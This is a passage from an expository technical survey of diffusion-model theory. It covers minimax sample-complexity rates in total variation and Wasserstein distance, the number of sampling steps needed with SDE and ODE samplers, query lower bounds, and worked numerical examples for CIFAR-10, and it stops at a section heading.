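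Near the faces of the cube, the density must also have infinitely many bounded derivatives. Both this condition and the lower bound 1/C are assumed because the score divides by the density, which magnifies errors wherever p_t is small. Well inside the cube, the lower bound keeps p_t from becoming too small. At the edge, p_t drops towards zero despite the lower bound, but the extra smoothness makes the numerator accurate enough to keep the error small after the division.

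The density must be this smooth in a strip about n^(−1/(2s+d)) wide. The strip narrows as n grows, so it does not affect the rate, but when d is large it takes up most of the cube. At d = 10, s = 2 and n = 10^7, it is about 0.32 wide and contains 98% of the cube's volume.

### A network built from blurred splines

The proof first approximates the data density with M B-splines, which are smooth local bumps, each a product of d one-dimensional piecewise polynomials. M bumps can cover the cube at a spacing of about M^(−1/d), and within one cell a density of smoothness s differs from a polynomial by about (spacing)^s, so the approximation error is of order M^(−s/d).

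The forward process shrinks and blurs the density, and this operation is linear. Blurring a weighted sum of splines therefore gives the same weighted sum of blurred splines:

p_t(x) ≈ Σ_j α_j E_j(x, t),

where E_j is the j-th spline after shrinking and blurring to noise level t. The weights α_j do not depend on t, so a single set of them serves all noise levels. The noise is independent across coordinates, which makes every E_j a product of d one-dimensional integrals. Oko and colleagues show that a small network can compute each E_j, with a size that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the accuracy. Another sum of this kind approximates ∇p_t, and a further small network carries out the division.

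The whole network has about M (log M)^8 non-zero weights. At every noise level, its squared score error is at most of order

M^(−2s/d) log M / σ_t².

The factor 1/σ_t² grows like 1/(2t) as t falls to zero, but its integral over time grows only logarithmically, so stopping at an extremely small noise level barely increases the error. The error summed over all noise levels is M^(−2s/d) up to logarithmic factors.

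### Balancing network size against sample size

This construction uses the true density, which is unknown. Training has to find a good network from n examples, and a class that contains a good approximation may also contain networks that fit those examples but generalize poorly. To control this risk, Oko and colleagues limit the network's depth, its width, and the number and size of its non-zero weights, and cap its output at about √(log n)/σ_t.

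They measure the size of the resulting class by its covering number, which is the smallest number of networks such that every network in the class has nearly the same loss as one of them. Its logarithm is of order M, up to powers of log M. The expected score error of the network with the smallest training loss, summed over noise levels, is then at most of order

M^(−2s/d) + M/n,

again up to logarithms. The first term is the approximation error, which falls as the network grows. The second is the price of choosing among many networks with few data. They are equal at M = n^(d/(2s+d)), and both are then n^(−2s/(2s+d)). At d = 10, s = 2 and n = 10^7, the best number of splines is 100,000 and each term is 0.01. A class this small cannot contain the empirical score, which at low noise needs a separate narrow bump for each of the n training points.

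The theorem assumes that training finds the best network in the class, and Oko and colleagues do not analyse the optimisation. The theorem's training loss averages over all noise levels and noise vectors for each training point, but they also analyse the practical case where training draws these at random. If training draws the noise levels uniformly, the proof needs the number of noised copies per training point to grow as a power of n, because the regression targets vary so widely near zero noise. If training instead draws t with density proportional to 1/t and multiplies the loss by t, one noised copy per training point is enough.

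Adding the small errors from starting at a Gaussian and stopping early gives a TV error of at most order n^(−s/(2s+d)) (log n)^8. Oko and colleagues prove a lower bound for Besov classes that matches this rate except for the logarithms. Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2025) report a flaw in a concentration lemma used to prove the upper bound, and supply a repair, in *Generalization bounds for score-based generative models*.

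### The faster rate in Wasserstein distance

Undetectable ripples in a density cause less error in W1 than in TV. Flattening ripples of width r and height r^s requires moving probability mass of order r^s a distance of order r, so their W1 error is of order r^(s+1). For undetectable ripples of width r = n^(−1/(2s+d)), this is n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d)). Niles-Weed and Berthet proved in 2022 that this is a lower bound for W1 and that a wavelet estimator attains it in three or more dimensions. At d = 10 and s = 2, with constants set to 1, a W1 error of 0.1 takes about 46,000 samples, compared with 10 million for a TV error of 0.1.

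On a bounded cube, a TV bound also bounds W1, but this route yields only the slower rate n^(−s/(2s+d)). Oko and colleagues gain the missing factor from the fact that a score error at noise level t can displace a path by only about √t before generation ends. Errors at low noise, where the score is hardest to learn, do little damage in W1. Up to logarithms, the score errors between noise levels t and 2t add to W1 at most

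√t × (the root of the summed squared score error over that range).

At the noise level n^(−2/(2s+d)), the first factor is n^(−1/(2s+d)) and the second is n^(−s/(2s+d)), so their product is the desired rate. At higher noise levels the first factor is larger, so the score error must be smaller. A single network of M splines does not achieve this, because its error term M/n, which comes from the size of the class, is the same at all noise levels. The noised density needs far fewer splines at higher noise levels. About t^(−d/2) are enough at noise level t, because p_t hardly varies over distances below √t.

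The proof therefore uses one network for all noise levels up to about n^(−2/(2s+d)). It splits the range above that into about log n intervals, within each of which the noise level at most doubles, and trains a separate network on each, sized for its noise levels. In the example with d = 10, s = 2 and n = 10^7, a network for t = 0.1 needs 100,000 pieces, but one for t = 0.4 needs only about 100. A single network of 100,000 pieces has a root score error of 0.1 even at t = 1, and contributes 0.1 to W1. With separate networks, the largest contribution is about 0.03, at t = 0.1.

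The networks must be slightly larger than t^(−d/2), and the resulting rate is n^(−(s+1−η)/(2s+d)) for any fixed η > 0. Practitioners do not normally train a dozen networks for different noise ranges. Oko and colleagues suggest, without proof, that ordinary training may have a similar effect, because gradient methods can favour sparse solutions and common loss weights put more emphasis on high noise.

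### What later theorems removed and added

The lower bound on the density is the most restrictive of these assumptions. It rules out distributions with well-separated clusters, since the density between two clusters must be close to zero. *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a density on a cube bounded between two positive constants satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition under which Langevin dynamics already works well. Langevin dynamics is an older sampler that follows the score of the data distribution itself, with added noise but without a sequence of noise levels. The setting of Oko and colleagues therefore excludes the distributions for which diffusion models should have an advantage.

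Zhang and colleagues assume only sub-Gaussian tails and a smoothness of at most 2. They replace the neural network with a kernel estimate of the score, which divides an estimate of the density's gradient by an estimate of the density. They set the score to zero wherever the estimated density is below about 1/(n t^(d/2)). Here t is the variance of the added noise. Above this threshold, the squared error of the gradient estimate is proportional to the density, so dividing by a low density does not increase the density-weighted error of the score. The sub-Gaussian tails keep the probability of the remaining region small enough that setting the score to zero there adds little error.

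Their proof shows that, for any sub-Gaussian distribution, the TV between the output and the data blurred with noise of variance t_0 is at most about n^(−1/2) t_0^(−d/4). It uses smoothness only to bound the distance between the blurred data and the data, which is about t_0^(s/2). Stopping at t_0 = n^(−2/(2s+d)) makes the two errors equal and gives the minimax rate. The rate from this argument stays at n^(−2/(d+4)) for every s above 2, because Gaussian blur changes even a very smooth density by an amount of order t_0. Dou and colleagues, who use other kernels, reach the minimax TV rate at any smoothness and without a logarithmic factor, but for densities on an interval with a known positive lower bound.

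Cai and Li (2025), in *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models*, extend the TV rate to the ODE sampler, again for sub-Gaussian data and s ≤ 2. Setting the score estimate to zero below a threshold makes it jump at the threshold. Fresh noise smooths over such jumps in the SDE sampler, but the ODE sampler also needs accurate derivatives of the score. Cai and Li therefore reduce the estimate smoothly to zero between the threshold and half the threshold, and show that this makes both the estimate and its derivatives accurate enough. Their theorem also covers the error from taking finitely many steps.

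Stéphanovitch and colleagues again use neural networks and measure error in W1. They prove the rate n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d)) up to logarithms, without the extra η, for every s > 0, for both samplers, and for data on a bounded convex set or on the whole space. They require the density to decay in a controlled way towards the boundary or infinity, rather than to have a positive lower bound. Together with the smoothness of the density, this condition implies that the score is regular, so standard results on approximation by networks apply without a special spline basis, which makes the proof considerably shorter. They also report an apparent gap in a 2024 proof by Fukumizu and colleagues for flow matching, a related method that learns the velocity of an ODE directly. Kunkel and Trabs (2025) avoid the problem with a different condition on the velocity.

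*Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* shows that tails heavier than Gaussian leave the TV rate unchanged up to logarithms if they decay exponentially. Polynomial tails slow the rate because more of the probability lies where samples are scarce and because the final blur distorts the density over a wider region. A tail index γ means that the density falls at least as fast as ‖x‖^(−(1+γ+d)). At d = 10, s = 2 and γ = 1, where the variance can be infinite, the upper bound for a TV of 0.1 is about 3 × 10^29 samples, compared with 10^7 at the unchanged rate. It is not known whether the rate for polynomial tails is optimal.

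| Work | Assumptions on the density | Score estimate and sampler | Distance | Rate, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oko and colleagues | On a cube, between 1/C and C, very smooth near the edge, s > 0 | Neural network, SDE | TV | n^(−s/(2s+d)) |
| Oko and colleagues | The same | One network per noise range, SDE | W1 | n^(−(s+1−η)/(2s+d)) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sub-Gaussian, s ≤ 2 | Kernel, SDE | TV | n^(−s/(2s+d)) |
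| Cai and Li | Sub-Gaussian, s ≤ 2 | Kernel, ODE | TV | n^(−s/(2s+d)) |
| Stéphanovitch and colleagues | Bounded convex support or sub-Gaussian tails, controlled decay, s > 0, d ≥ 3 | Neural network, SDE or ODE | W1 | n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d)) |
| *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* | Exponential tails, s > 0 | Kernel, SDE | TV | n^(−s/(2s+d)) |
| *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* | Polynomial tails with index γ, s > 0 | Kernel, SDE | TV | n^(−a), with a = 2s(γ+1) / (4s(d+γ+1) + d(d+2γ+2)) |

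All of these theorems except the last have matching lower bounds, up to the η in the second row. Over three years, the conditions on tails, floor and sampler have become much weaker, but the TV exponent has stayed the same, and it cannot improve when smoothness is the only structure assumed.

### Sample sizes for small colour pictures

A TV of ε takes about ε^(−(2+d/s)) samples, so doubling s helps as much as halving d. The colour pictures of CIFAR-10 have d = 3,072. With ε = 0.1 and all constants ignored, the rates give these sample sizes:

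| Smoothness s | Samples for TV 0.1 | Samples for W1 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^3074 | 10^1537 |
| 2 | 10^1538 | 10^1025 |
| 1,536 | 10^4 | 10^4 |

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. At s = 2, the rate gives a TV of 0.993 for n = 50,000, which is almost no guarantee, since TV never exceeds 1. For the rate to give a TV of 0.1 with the same n, s would have to be about 1,140.

This much smoothness is a very strong assumption. If all derivatives up to the 1,536th are at most 1, a sine wave that completes one cycle across the cube can have a height of at most π^(−1536), or about 10^(−764). At s = 2 the limit is 0.1. Only waves longer than 2π, about three times the width of the cube, avoid this limit. Including ordinary densities means allowing larger derivatives, which increases the required sample size. The 1,536th derivative of the standard Gaussian density on a line is about 10^2113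 at zero. In the usual calculation, a bound L on the derivatives multiplies the sample size by L^(d/s), which here is L². A class wide enough to include a Gaussian also includes densities that are vastly harder to learn, so the figure of 10^4 does not apply to it.

Other constants are just as large. Oko and colleagues assume a density between 1/C and C on a cube of volume 2^d. The uniform density on this cube is 2^(−d), so C must be at least 2^d, which is about 10^925 for CIFAR-10. In the first version of their paper, a lower bound on the noised density inside the cube contains the factor exp(−d²/2), or about 10^(−2,000,000). The proof could use exp(−d/2) instead, because ‖y‖² is at most d for every point y of the cube, but that factor is still about 10^(−667).

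Logarithmic factors also increase the required number of samples. With the factor (log n)^8 included and other constants still at 1, the number at s = 1,536 rises from 10^4 to about 10^76. Cai and Li's bound has an explicit factor (log n)^((d+1)/2), which alone raises the number at s = 2 from 10^1538 to about 10^(18,000,000).

All these constants come from upper bounds, and a better proof might shrink them. The constants in the lower bounds are unspecified and may be very small for large d. The table therefore shows how the rate behaves when d grows and s does not, but it does not establish that 10^1538 samples would be enough or that so many are necessary.

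The W1 column is even more sensitive to the scale of the error. Over 3,072 coordinates, a W1 of 0.1 is about 0.002 per coordinate, a fraction of one brightness step if the 256 steps span −1 to 1. If the permitted error is 0.05 per coordinate, ε is about 2.8, and the formula with constants set to 1 gives less than one sample.

### What reaching the minimax rate shows

The theorems show that learning scores at many noise levels does not worsen the exponent of the rate. This was not obvious, since a diffusion model never fits the density itself. Classical kernel density estimates have the same TV rate, and Liang showed in 2021 that generative adversarial networks also reach minimax rates for smooth densities. These networks learn to generate data by competing with a second network that tries to tell real data from generated data. Goyal and Póczos (2026), in *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution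 Learning*, note that diffusion models nevertheless often perform better in practice. They suspect that the difference comes from optimisation, which the theorems assume to be perfect.

Optimality in this sense is also little evidence that a model produces anything new. Cai and Li's estimator is the empirical score, faded out in sparse regions. If n is large enough that the fading matters only in the tails, their sampler is almost the same as picking a training point at random and adding Gaussian noise of variance n^(−2/(2s+d)), which is a standard deviation of about 0.2 at d = 2, s = 2 and n = 10,000. This procedure is still minimax optimal because, with so many points, the noisy copies overlap.

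The same estimator fails on pictures. It keeps its estimate of the score at a point x only where the sum over training points of exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/(2τ)) exceeds about half of log n, where τ is the noise variance, and sets the score to zero elsewhere. A noised picture lies at a squared distance of about 3,072 τ even from the picture it came from, so each term is at most about e^(−1536). With 50,000 pictures, the sum is far below the threshold, and the estimated score is zero at practically every noised picture, whatever the noise level. The optimality theorem still holds, but it concerns sample sizes that no picture collection will ever reach.

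Without any smoothness assumption, the benchmark is weaker still. Setting s = 0 in the W1 rate gives n^(−1/d), which the training set itself attains in three or more dimensions, so a program that returns a random training example is minimax optimal. Among n points in a d-dimensional cube, the typical distance from a fresh draw to the nearest point is of order n^(−1/d), and matching the two distributions generally requires moving mass at least about that far. Dudley's 1969 result implies that the training set does no better when the density is smooth. At d = 10, bringing W1 down to 0.1 takes 10^10 stored examples, compared with 46,000 for an estimator that uses a smoothness of 2.

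De Bortoli (2022) proved the rate n^(−1/d) for diffusion models by assuming a network that fits the empirical score almost perfectly. Oko and colleagues observe that this argument cannot yield a faster rate under any assumption on the data, because such a model is essentially a copy of the training set. The bound of Wu and Cai for data without smoothness has the same exponent when the subspace dimension k equals d. A model that only memorises its training set can therefore meet a W1 guarantee at the rate n^(−1/d), but not at a faster rate. In TV, an unblurred copy of the training set is at distance 1 from any density for every n.

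The rates also describe the worst density in each class, which Goyal and Póczos argue is the wrong target. They instead study the average error under a prior, a probability distribution over the possible data distributions. Their priors favour a small number of well-separated distributions and give little weight to slightly rippled versions of each. The sparse dimension k measures how spread out the prior is and is unrelated to the intrinsic dimension of the data. The best estimator's average TV error is at least of order √(k/n), and under mild extra conditions some estimator attains this rate up to a logarithmic factor. With k = 3,072 and constants set to 1, a TV error of 0.1 would take about 300,000 samples.

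This estimator requires knowing the prior in advance, and Goyal and Póczos do not analyse how much computation it needs or connect it with trained networks. No one knows whether image distributions behave like draws from a sparse prior. The families of rippled densities used to prove the minimax lower bounds have an infinite sparse dimension, so the exponential sample sizes depend on treating all those ripples as equally plausible.

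## Sampling steps and early stopping

A diffusion model learns the score from n training samples, then generates each point in N sampling steps, each of which evaluates the network once. Raising N from 50 to 1,000 requires no more training data, but it reduces only the step error.

At fixed smoothness, the required number of training samples n grows exponentially with the dimension d, whereas the number of sampling steps N grows at most about linearly in d for practically any data distribution. If a class of distributions is hard to learn, then its scores must be hard to estimate, because sampling with the estimated scores adds only polynomial work. Chen and colleagues use this argument to extend known computational hardness results, such as those for learning mixtures of Gaussians, to score estimation.

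### How the number of steps grows with dimension and accuracy

A sampler holds the score fixed during each step, while the true score changes. To bound the resulting error, Chen and colleagues assume that the score is L-Lipschitz at every noise level. In a step of length h, the added noise has variance 2h in each coordinate and moves the point by about √(2hd), so the score changes by at most about L√(2hd). Girsanov's theorem then gives a KL divergence of about the square of this change times the running time T, or 2L²dhT, so the TV is at most about L√(dhT). For a TV of ε, h must be about ε²/(L²dT), and the number of steps N = T/h is about L²d/ε², omitting a factor of T² that grows only logarithmically. With d = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and L = 1, N is about 300,000.

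The constant L can be very large at low noise. If the data are a single point, the score is −x/σ_t² up to a shift, so L = 1/σ_t², which is about 5,000 at t = 0.0001. Early stopping keeps L finite, but the general bound on L for data in a ball is still large. For a ball of radius √d, Chen and colleagues obtain a step count of order d^7/(ε_TV² ε_W^8), where ε_W is the W2 distance between the data and the slightly noised data. This count is polynomial in d, but with d = 3,072, ε_TV = 0.1 and ε_W = 1 it is about 10^26 steps, too many to run in practice.

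Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues (2023) removed the Lipschitz condition in *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization*. They assume only that the data have a finite second moment, and they scale the data to unit variance in every direction. With about d log²(1/δ)/ε² steps, the KL divergence between the output and the data noised to level δ is below ε², so the TV distance is below ε. The best earlier bound without a smoothness condition was quadratic in d.

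Their sampler takes steps of length at most κ above noise level 1. Below that, each step is at most κ times the noise level at which it ends. With κ = 0.01, the sampler gets from noise level 1 to 0.0001 in about 930 steps. Covering the same range in equal steps as short as the last one would take about a million.

The linear dependence on d comes from an identity about the covariance of the clean point X_0 given the noised point X_t. This covariance determines how fast the score varies from place to place, and its mean square controls the step error. Bounding each noise level separately allows a mean square of order d², which leads to the quadratic result. By the identity, however, the mean square is proportional to the rate at which the average covariance changes with t. The variances of the d coordinates sum to d, and the reverse process removes this uncertainty only once, so the mean square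 can be large only for a short time. The total step error is then of order κ d log(1/δ). Reaching δ in N steps requires κ to be about log(1/δ)/N, so the error is of order d log²(1/δ)/N.

Pinsker's inequality turns this KL bound into a TV error of order √(d/N). *O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions* (Li and Yan, 2024) tracks the TV error through each step of the reverse process and proves the faster rate d/N, up to logarithms. Halving the target TV error therefore roughly doubles the number of steps instead of quadrupling it. The result requires only a finite first moment, which may be as large as any fixed power of N, and the bound multiplies the score error by only √(log N).

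Jain and Zhang (2025), in *A Sharp KL-Convergence Analysis for Diffusion Models under Minimal Assumptions*, reach the same dependence on accuracy in KL divergence, which is a stronger measure. Their sampler follows the ODE slightly past the intended noise level, then adds a little noise to return to it. In an SDE step of length h, the point moves a distance of order √h, so the score changes by that order, and holding it fixed misplaces the endpoint by about h^(3/2). In an ODE step, the point moves only a distance of order h, so the endpoint is misplaced by about h². Noise of variance about h turns a misplacement Δ into a KL divergence of order Δ²/h, which is h² for the SDE step and h³ for the ODE step. Over 1/h steps, the totals are h for the SDE and h² for the ODE. With the dependence on d included, the KL divergence is of order d²/N² instead of d/N.

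All of these samplers need a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. *High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions* (2026) contrasts such methods with older ones for simpler densities, which correct the step error by accepting or rejecting each move and need a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). *High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions* (2026) brings this kind of correction to diffusion models. The true transition of the reverse process over one step is not Gaussian, so a Gaussian step has an error that no choice of centre can remove. Rejection sampling proposes a point from the Gaussian and accepts it with a probability proportional to the ratio of the true density to the Gaussian one. This ratio depends on the difference in log-density between two points, which is the integral of the score along a path between them.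 The method estimates this integral by evaluating the score at random places on the path, so it does not need the density itself.

The number of steps is then about d times a power of log(1/ε), for any data with a finite second moment. Mirafzali and Marinescu note that nobody has implemented the sampler. The theorem measures error in the bounded-Lipschitz metric, which compares two distributions' averages of functions with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. It also requires a score error of about ε, so a smaller ε requires more data. At the minimax rate for Lipschitz scores, a score error of ε takes about ε^(−(d+4)) samples. At d = 10, halving ε takes about 16,000 times as much data but only slightly more steps.

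| Work | Sampler | Assumptions on the data | Steps, up to logarithms | Error | Steps for d = 3,072, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | SDE | L-Lipschitz scores, finite second moment | L²d/ε² | TV ε | 300,000 L² |
| Benton and colleagues | SDE | Finite second moment | d/ε² | KL ε² | 300,000 |
| Li and Yan | SDE | Finite first moment | d/ε | TV ε | 30,000 |
| Jain and Zhang | ODE with added noise | Finite second moment | d/ε | KL ε² | 30,000 |
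| *High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions* | Rejection steps | Finite second moment | d | Bounded-Lipschitz ε | 3,000 |

All but the first of these results compare the output with slightly noised data or use a weaker metric, because the TV distance to the unnoised data can equal 1. The last column omits logarithmic factors, which are not small. Li and Yan's bound, for example, contains log³ N. With that factor included and the constant set to 1, the bound gives about 220 million steps to reach a TV distance of 0.1.

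Practitioners use far fewer sampling steps than the theorems specify. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe a method that matched a standard 1,000-step sampler with 50 to 80 network evaluations. This does not conflict with the theorems, because visual quality is a looser test than total variation distance and the theorems cover every distribution with a finite moment. In theory, smoother scores also reduce the number of steps. If the estimated scores are L-Lipschitz, the ordinary SDE sampler needs about L√d steps, which is 55 for d = 3,072 and L = 1.

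### Why deterministic samplers need an accurate derivative

A score estimate can be close to the true score everywhere and still have a very different derivative. An SDE step adds fresh noise that masks the error in the derivative, but an ODE step adds none.

Suppose the learned score on a line equals the true score plus 0.01 sin(x/w), with w = 0.0001. The error is at most 0.01, but its slope reaches 100. In one ODE step of length 0.005, the error displaces points by at most 0.00005. Neighbouring points spread apart where the error slopes upwards and crowd together where it slopes downwards. The displacement has a slope of up to 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so it multiplies the local density by factors between 1/1.5 and 1/0.5, creating narrow stripes. After this single step, the total variation distance between the densities with and without the error is 0.5/π ≈ 0.16.

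In an SDE step of the same length, the error displaces points twice as far, but the sampler also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 160 times the width of a stripe. The KL divergence from this step is 0.005 times the mean squared error, or 2.5 × 10^(−7), so the TV is at most about 0.00035. If w shrinks further, the size of the score error and the SDE bound stay the same, while the error's slope grows without limit. Denoising score matching measures the size of the error but not its slope, so a low training loss does not rule out this problem.

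Li and Yan quote the best bound for the ODE sampler, from 2024 work by Li and colleagues for data of bounded size. For N well above d², the TV is at most of order

d/N + √d ε_score + d ε_Jac,

up to logarithms. Here ε_Jac is the average error in the matrix of derivatives of the score, in operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. The factor d arises because the ODE changes the log-density along a path at a rate given by the sum of d diagonal derivatives, each of which can be wrong by ε_Jac. For d = 3,072, keeping the last term below 0.1 requires ε_Jac of about 0.00003, and keeping the middle term below 0.1 requires ε_score of about 0.002.

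A weaker condition on only the sum of the diagonal derivatives is also enough, but the known bounds are worse. Adding noise avoids the derivative condition, and Jain and Zhang's sampler, which does this, requires only a small score error. Another option is a smooth score estimate, such as Cai and Li's. It reaches the same rate in n as SDE samplers, so the derivative condition need not increase the exponent of the sample complexity.

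### How few score evaluations can be enough

A lower bound on the number of steps must hold for every possible sampler, including those that jump between noise levels in any order. *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (Xun and Price, April 2026) gave the first such bound. The sampler may evaluate the estimated score at any point and noise level, choosing each evaluation (a query) based on earlier results. Even when the data distribution is bounded with a little Gaussian noise added, and the score error is smaller than any chosen power of 1/d, a sampler needs at least √d queries in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, to achieve any TV error below 0.99. The best upper bound under the same conditions is of order d.

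The proof uses a data distribution with a narrow Gaussian on each corner in a random set of K corners of the cube {−1, 1}^d. This set, called a codebook, is hidden from the sampler, as is K, which may be exponentially large in d. At total noise level τ (a standard deviation), the score at x is (m(x) − x)/τ², where m(x) is an average of the K corners, weighted by their distance from x as in the empirical score.

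In high dimension, Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ has length very close to τ√d, so only the corners in the set at about that distance from x matter to m(x). If there are very many of them, their average is almost the same as if every corner of the cube were in the set, so the score carries no information about which corners are. If there are almost certainly none, noised data practically never reach x. A bound on the average score error over noised data then does not constrain the estimate at x, which can again equal the score for the full cube. A query is informative only between these extremes, when K matches the noise level.

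The squared length of the noise varies by about τ²√d, which widens the range of K that one noise level can detect to a factor of about e^√d. The possible values of K span a factor of about 2^d, so an algorithm must try about d/√d = √d noise levels before it finds any hidden corner. For d = 3,072, log(2^d) is about 2,130 and √d is about 55, so the algorithm needs about 38 noise levels, with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored. Xun and Price also compute a proxy for the information in a query, for dimensions from 512 to 32,768, and find that the informative range of noise levels narrows in proportion to 1/√d.

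With fewer queries, the algorithm almost always receives the same values as it would for the full cube, so it cannot place its output near the hidden corners. Its Wasserstein error is at best a constant factor smaller than that of always returning the origin. The scores in this construction have Lipschitz constants L of order d, so the bound does not contradict faster samplers for smooth scores, but it excludes any general bound of the form L^a d^b with a + b below 1/2. Whether the worst-case growth is √d or d is open.

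An algorithm could try all these noise levels at once on many processors, so the codebook does not limit the number of sequential rounds. This matters for parallel samplers, which guess a whole path, evaluate the network at many points on it at once, and then correct the guess. In October 2026, Kou and Wang proved in *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* that about d^(1/3) rounds are necessary in the worst case, even with polynomially many queries in each round.

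The proof splits the coordinates into blocks, each with its own hidden codebook, and the codebook size increases from block to block. It uses a score estimate that is informative in a block only if the coordinates in all earlier blocks resemble a genuine noised sample. Real noised data almost always meet this condition, so the estimate remains accurate on average. An algorithm cannot meet it without knowing the earlier codebooks, and with high probability each round reveals at most one new codebook. More blocks would force more rounds, but each block would then have fewer coordinates and the codebook sizes would have to lie further apart. The best compromise gives the exponent 1/3, or about 15 rounds when d = 3,072.

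These distributions have nearly equal variance in all directions. For long, thin boxes whose side lengths shrink geometrically from one coordinate to the next, Kou and Wang prove that order d rounds are necessary, and a direct search achieves this order.

Particular distributions can be much easier to sample. *Smoothed Score Queries and the Complexity of Sampling* (Liu, 2026) studies Gaussian data with an unknown covariance matrix Σ. The score at a point y and noise variance τ is then −(Σ + τI)^(−1) y. Liu combines these vectors, all evaluated at one random point y but at geometrically spaced noise levels, to approximate Σ^(1/2) y, which has the distribution of the data. The number of queries is of order (log κ + ℓ)ℓ, where ℓ = log(e√d/ε) and κ is the largest ratio of variances the method allows. With κ = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, this is about 100 queries for d = 3,072 and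 about 300 for a dimension a million times larger. Standard step-by-step samplers can need about √d steps even for a Gaussian. The result shows that the lower bounds describe worst cases, but the method requires exact scores and exactly Gaussian data, so it is not a sampler for pictures.

Needing few sampling steps is also not evidence that a model has learned the data distribution. For data that take countably many values, Mirafzali and Marinescu report a bound in which the KL error from using N steps is of order H²/N, where H is the entropy of the data. A model that uses the exact empirical score of 50,000 training pictures samples from such a distribution, with H = log 50,000 ≈ 10.8. With constants set to 1, the bound gives a TV of 0.1 at about 6,000 steps, whatever the number of pixels, even though the model only reproduces its training pictures almost exactly.

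### Where steps and samples meet

The step bounds are stated for a given score error. In practice, this error depends on n and on the lowest noise level at which the sampler evaluates the score. With N equal steps of length η, the last evaluation is at noise level η, so increasing N to make the steps smaller requires an accurate score at lower noise.

Wibisono and colleagues analyse this case with the empirical score and a floor in its denominator. For sub-Gaussian data with a Lipschitz score, the squared error at any noise level t ≥ η is of order η^(−d/2)/(nt) for small t, up to logarithms. At t = η this has the form t^(−d/2)/n, apart from one further power of t, like the sampling error of the kernel estimate for clean data. About

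d α^d / (η^(d/2+1) ε_score²)

samples are enough for a squared error of ε_score² at all noise levels down to η, where α measures the width of the data.

At η = 0.01 and d = 100, the factor η^(−d/2) alone is 10^100. The full theorem has e^(2η) − 1 ≈ 2η in place of η, which lowers the factor to about 10^85. It also contains (log n)^(d/2), which raises the required n to about 10^220 for α = 1.

The theorem applies only if the step size η is at least of order log(1 + α² log n / n^(2/d))/2, so that the blur contains enough samples, and at most of order log(1 + 1/(4L − 1))/2. At d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, with α, L and the constants set to 1, the lower limit is 1.2 and the upper limit is 0.14, so no step size qualifies. With the other values unchanged, a step size first qualifies at n ≈ 10^151.

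To turn this into a guarantee for the output, Wibisono and colleagues choose η ≈ ε²/(L²d), which keeps the step error in the bound of Chen and colleagues below ε. Substituting this step size gives a sample complexity of order

d^(d/2+2) α^d L^(d+2) / ε^(d+4).

At d = 100 and ε = 0.1, with α = L = 1, the step size is 0.0001 and the number of samples n is about 10^208. The minimax rate for a total variation error of 0.1 at smoothness s = 2 gives 10^52 samples.

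Most of this gap comes from the proof technique. With equal steps, the sampler has to go down to noise level 0.0001 only to keep the step error small. The bound then multiplies the largest score error by the whole running time, although the reverse process spends very little time near that noise level.

The sampler of Benton and colleagues takes steps proportional to the noise level, with ratio κ, so the stopping level δ can be chosen separately from the number of steps N. Increasing N between noise levels 1 and δ never requires the score at noise levels below δ. With κ = 0.01, halving δ adds only about 70 steps. But where the score error grows like t^(−d/2)/n, halving δ multiplies the number of training samples required by 2^(d/2), which is 32 at d = 10, about 10^15 at d = 100 and about 10^462 at d = 3,072.

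For smooth densities, this growth stops once the noise variance falls to about n^(−2/(2s+d)), because extra smoothing keeps the error constant below that level. If the smoothness is unknown, the choice of the stopping time δ determines how many samples are needed. Suppose the final noise on a CIFAR-10 picture should be no larger than one of the 256 brightness steps, which is 0.0078 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. The noise variance is then about 0.00006. With d = 3,072, substituting this variance for t makes the factor t^(−d/2) about 10^6,473. At this noise level, the bound gives no information about any model trained on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10.

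Oko and colleagues prove their main rates in total variation (TV) and Wasserstein-1 distance for a continuous-time sampler, and a separate theorem covers sampling with equal steps of size η in TV. If generation stops at noise level δ, the steps add an error of order η²/δ³ to the statistical error n^(−s/(2s+d)), up to logarithms. The step error therefore does not worsen the rate if η is at most δ^(1.5) n^(−s/(4s+2d)). The paper prints a sufficient step size with the factor δ^(−1.5), which would allow longer steps when sampling stops at lower noise, but the theorem implies δ^(1.5).

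At d = 10, s = 2 and n = 10^7, the statistical error is 0.1. With δ = 0.0001, the condition gives η ≈ 3 × 10^(−7), so the running time of 2.3 takes about 7 million steps. The step count of Benton and colleagues, d log²(1/δ)/ε², is about 85,000 for the same δ and ε = 0.1. The difference grows with n, because δ is a power of 1/n in theorems of this kind. The number of equal steps then grows as a power of n, while the number of steps proportional to the noise grows only as a power of log n.

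Other statistical theorems also leave out time discretisation. Mirafzali and Marinescu point this out for Tang and Yang's (2024) rates for data on curved surfaces. Wibisono and colleagues include it for the SDE sampler, and Cai and Li include it for the ODE sampler. For SDE samplers, leaving it out does not affect how n must grow, provided the learned score is as accurate at the noise levels the sampler visits as it is on average. For ODE samplers, the proof of a continuous-time theorem must also show that the derivative of the score learned from the samples is accurate.

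## Polynomial bounds when a network can represent the score

For densities known only to be smooth, the number of training samples n needed grows exponentially with the dimension d. Other papers prove bounds that are polynomial in d for the same training loss and samplers, but under different assumptions. The exponential bounds assume only a limit on how fast the density can vary, so the network must be large enough for the hardest such density. The polynomial bounds fix a class of networks with P parameters in D layers and assume that some network in the class approximates the true score well at every noise level. The sample size then depends on P and D, but the theorems don't determine how large P must be for a given kind of data.

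### One formula, two rates

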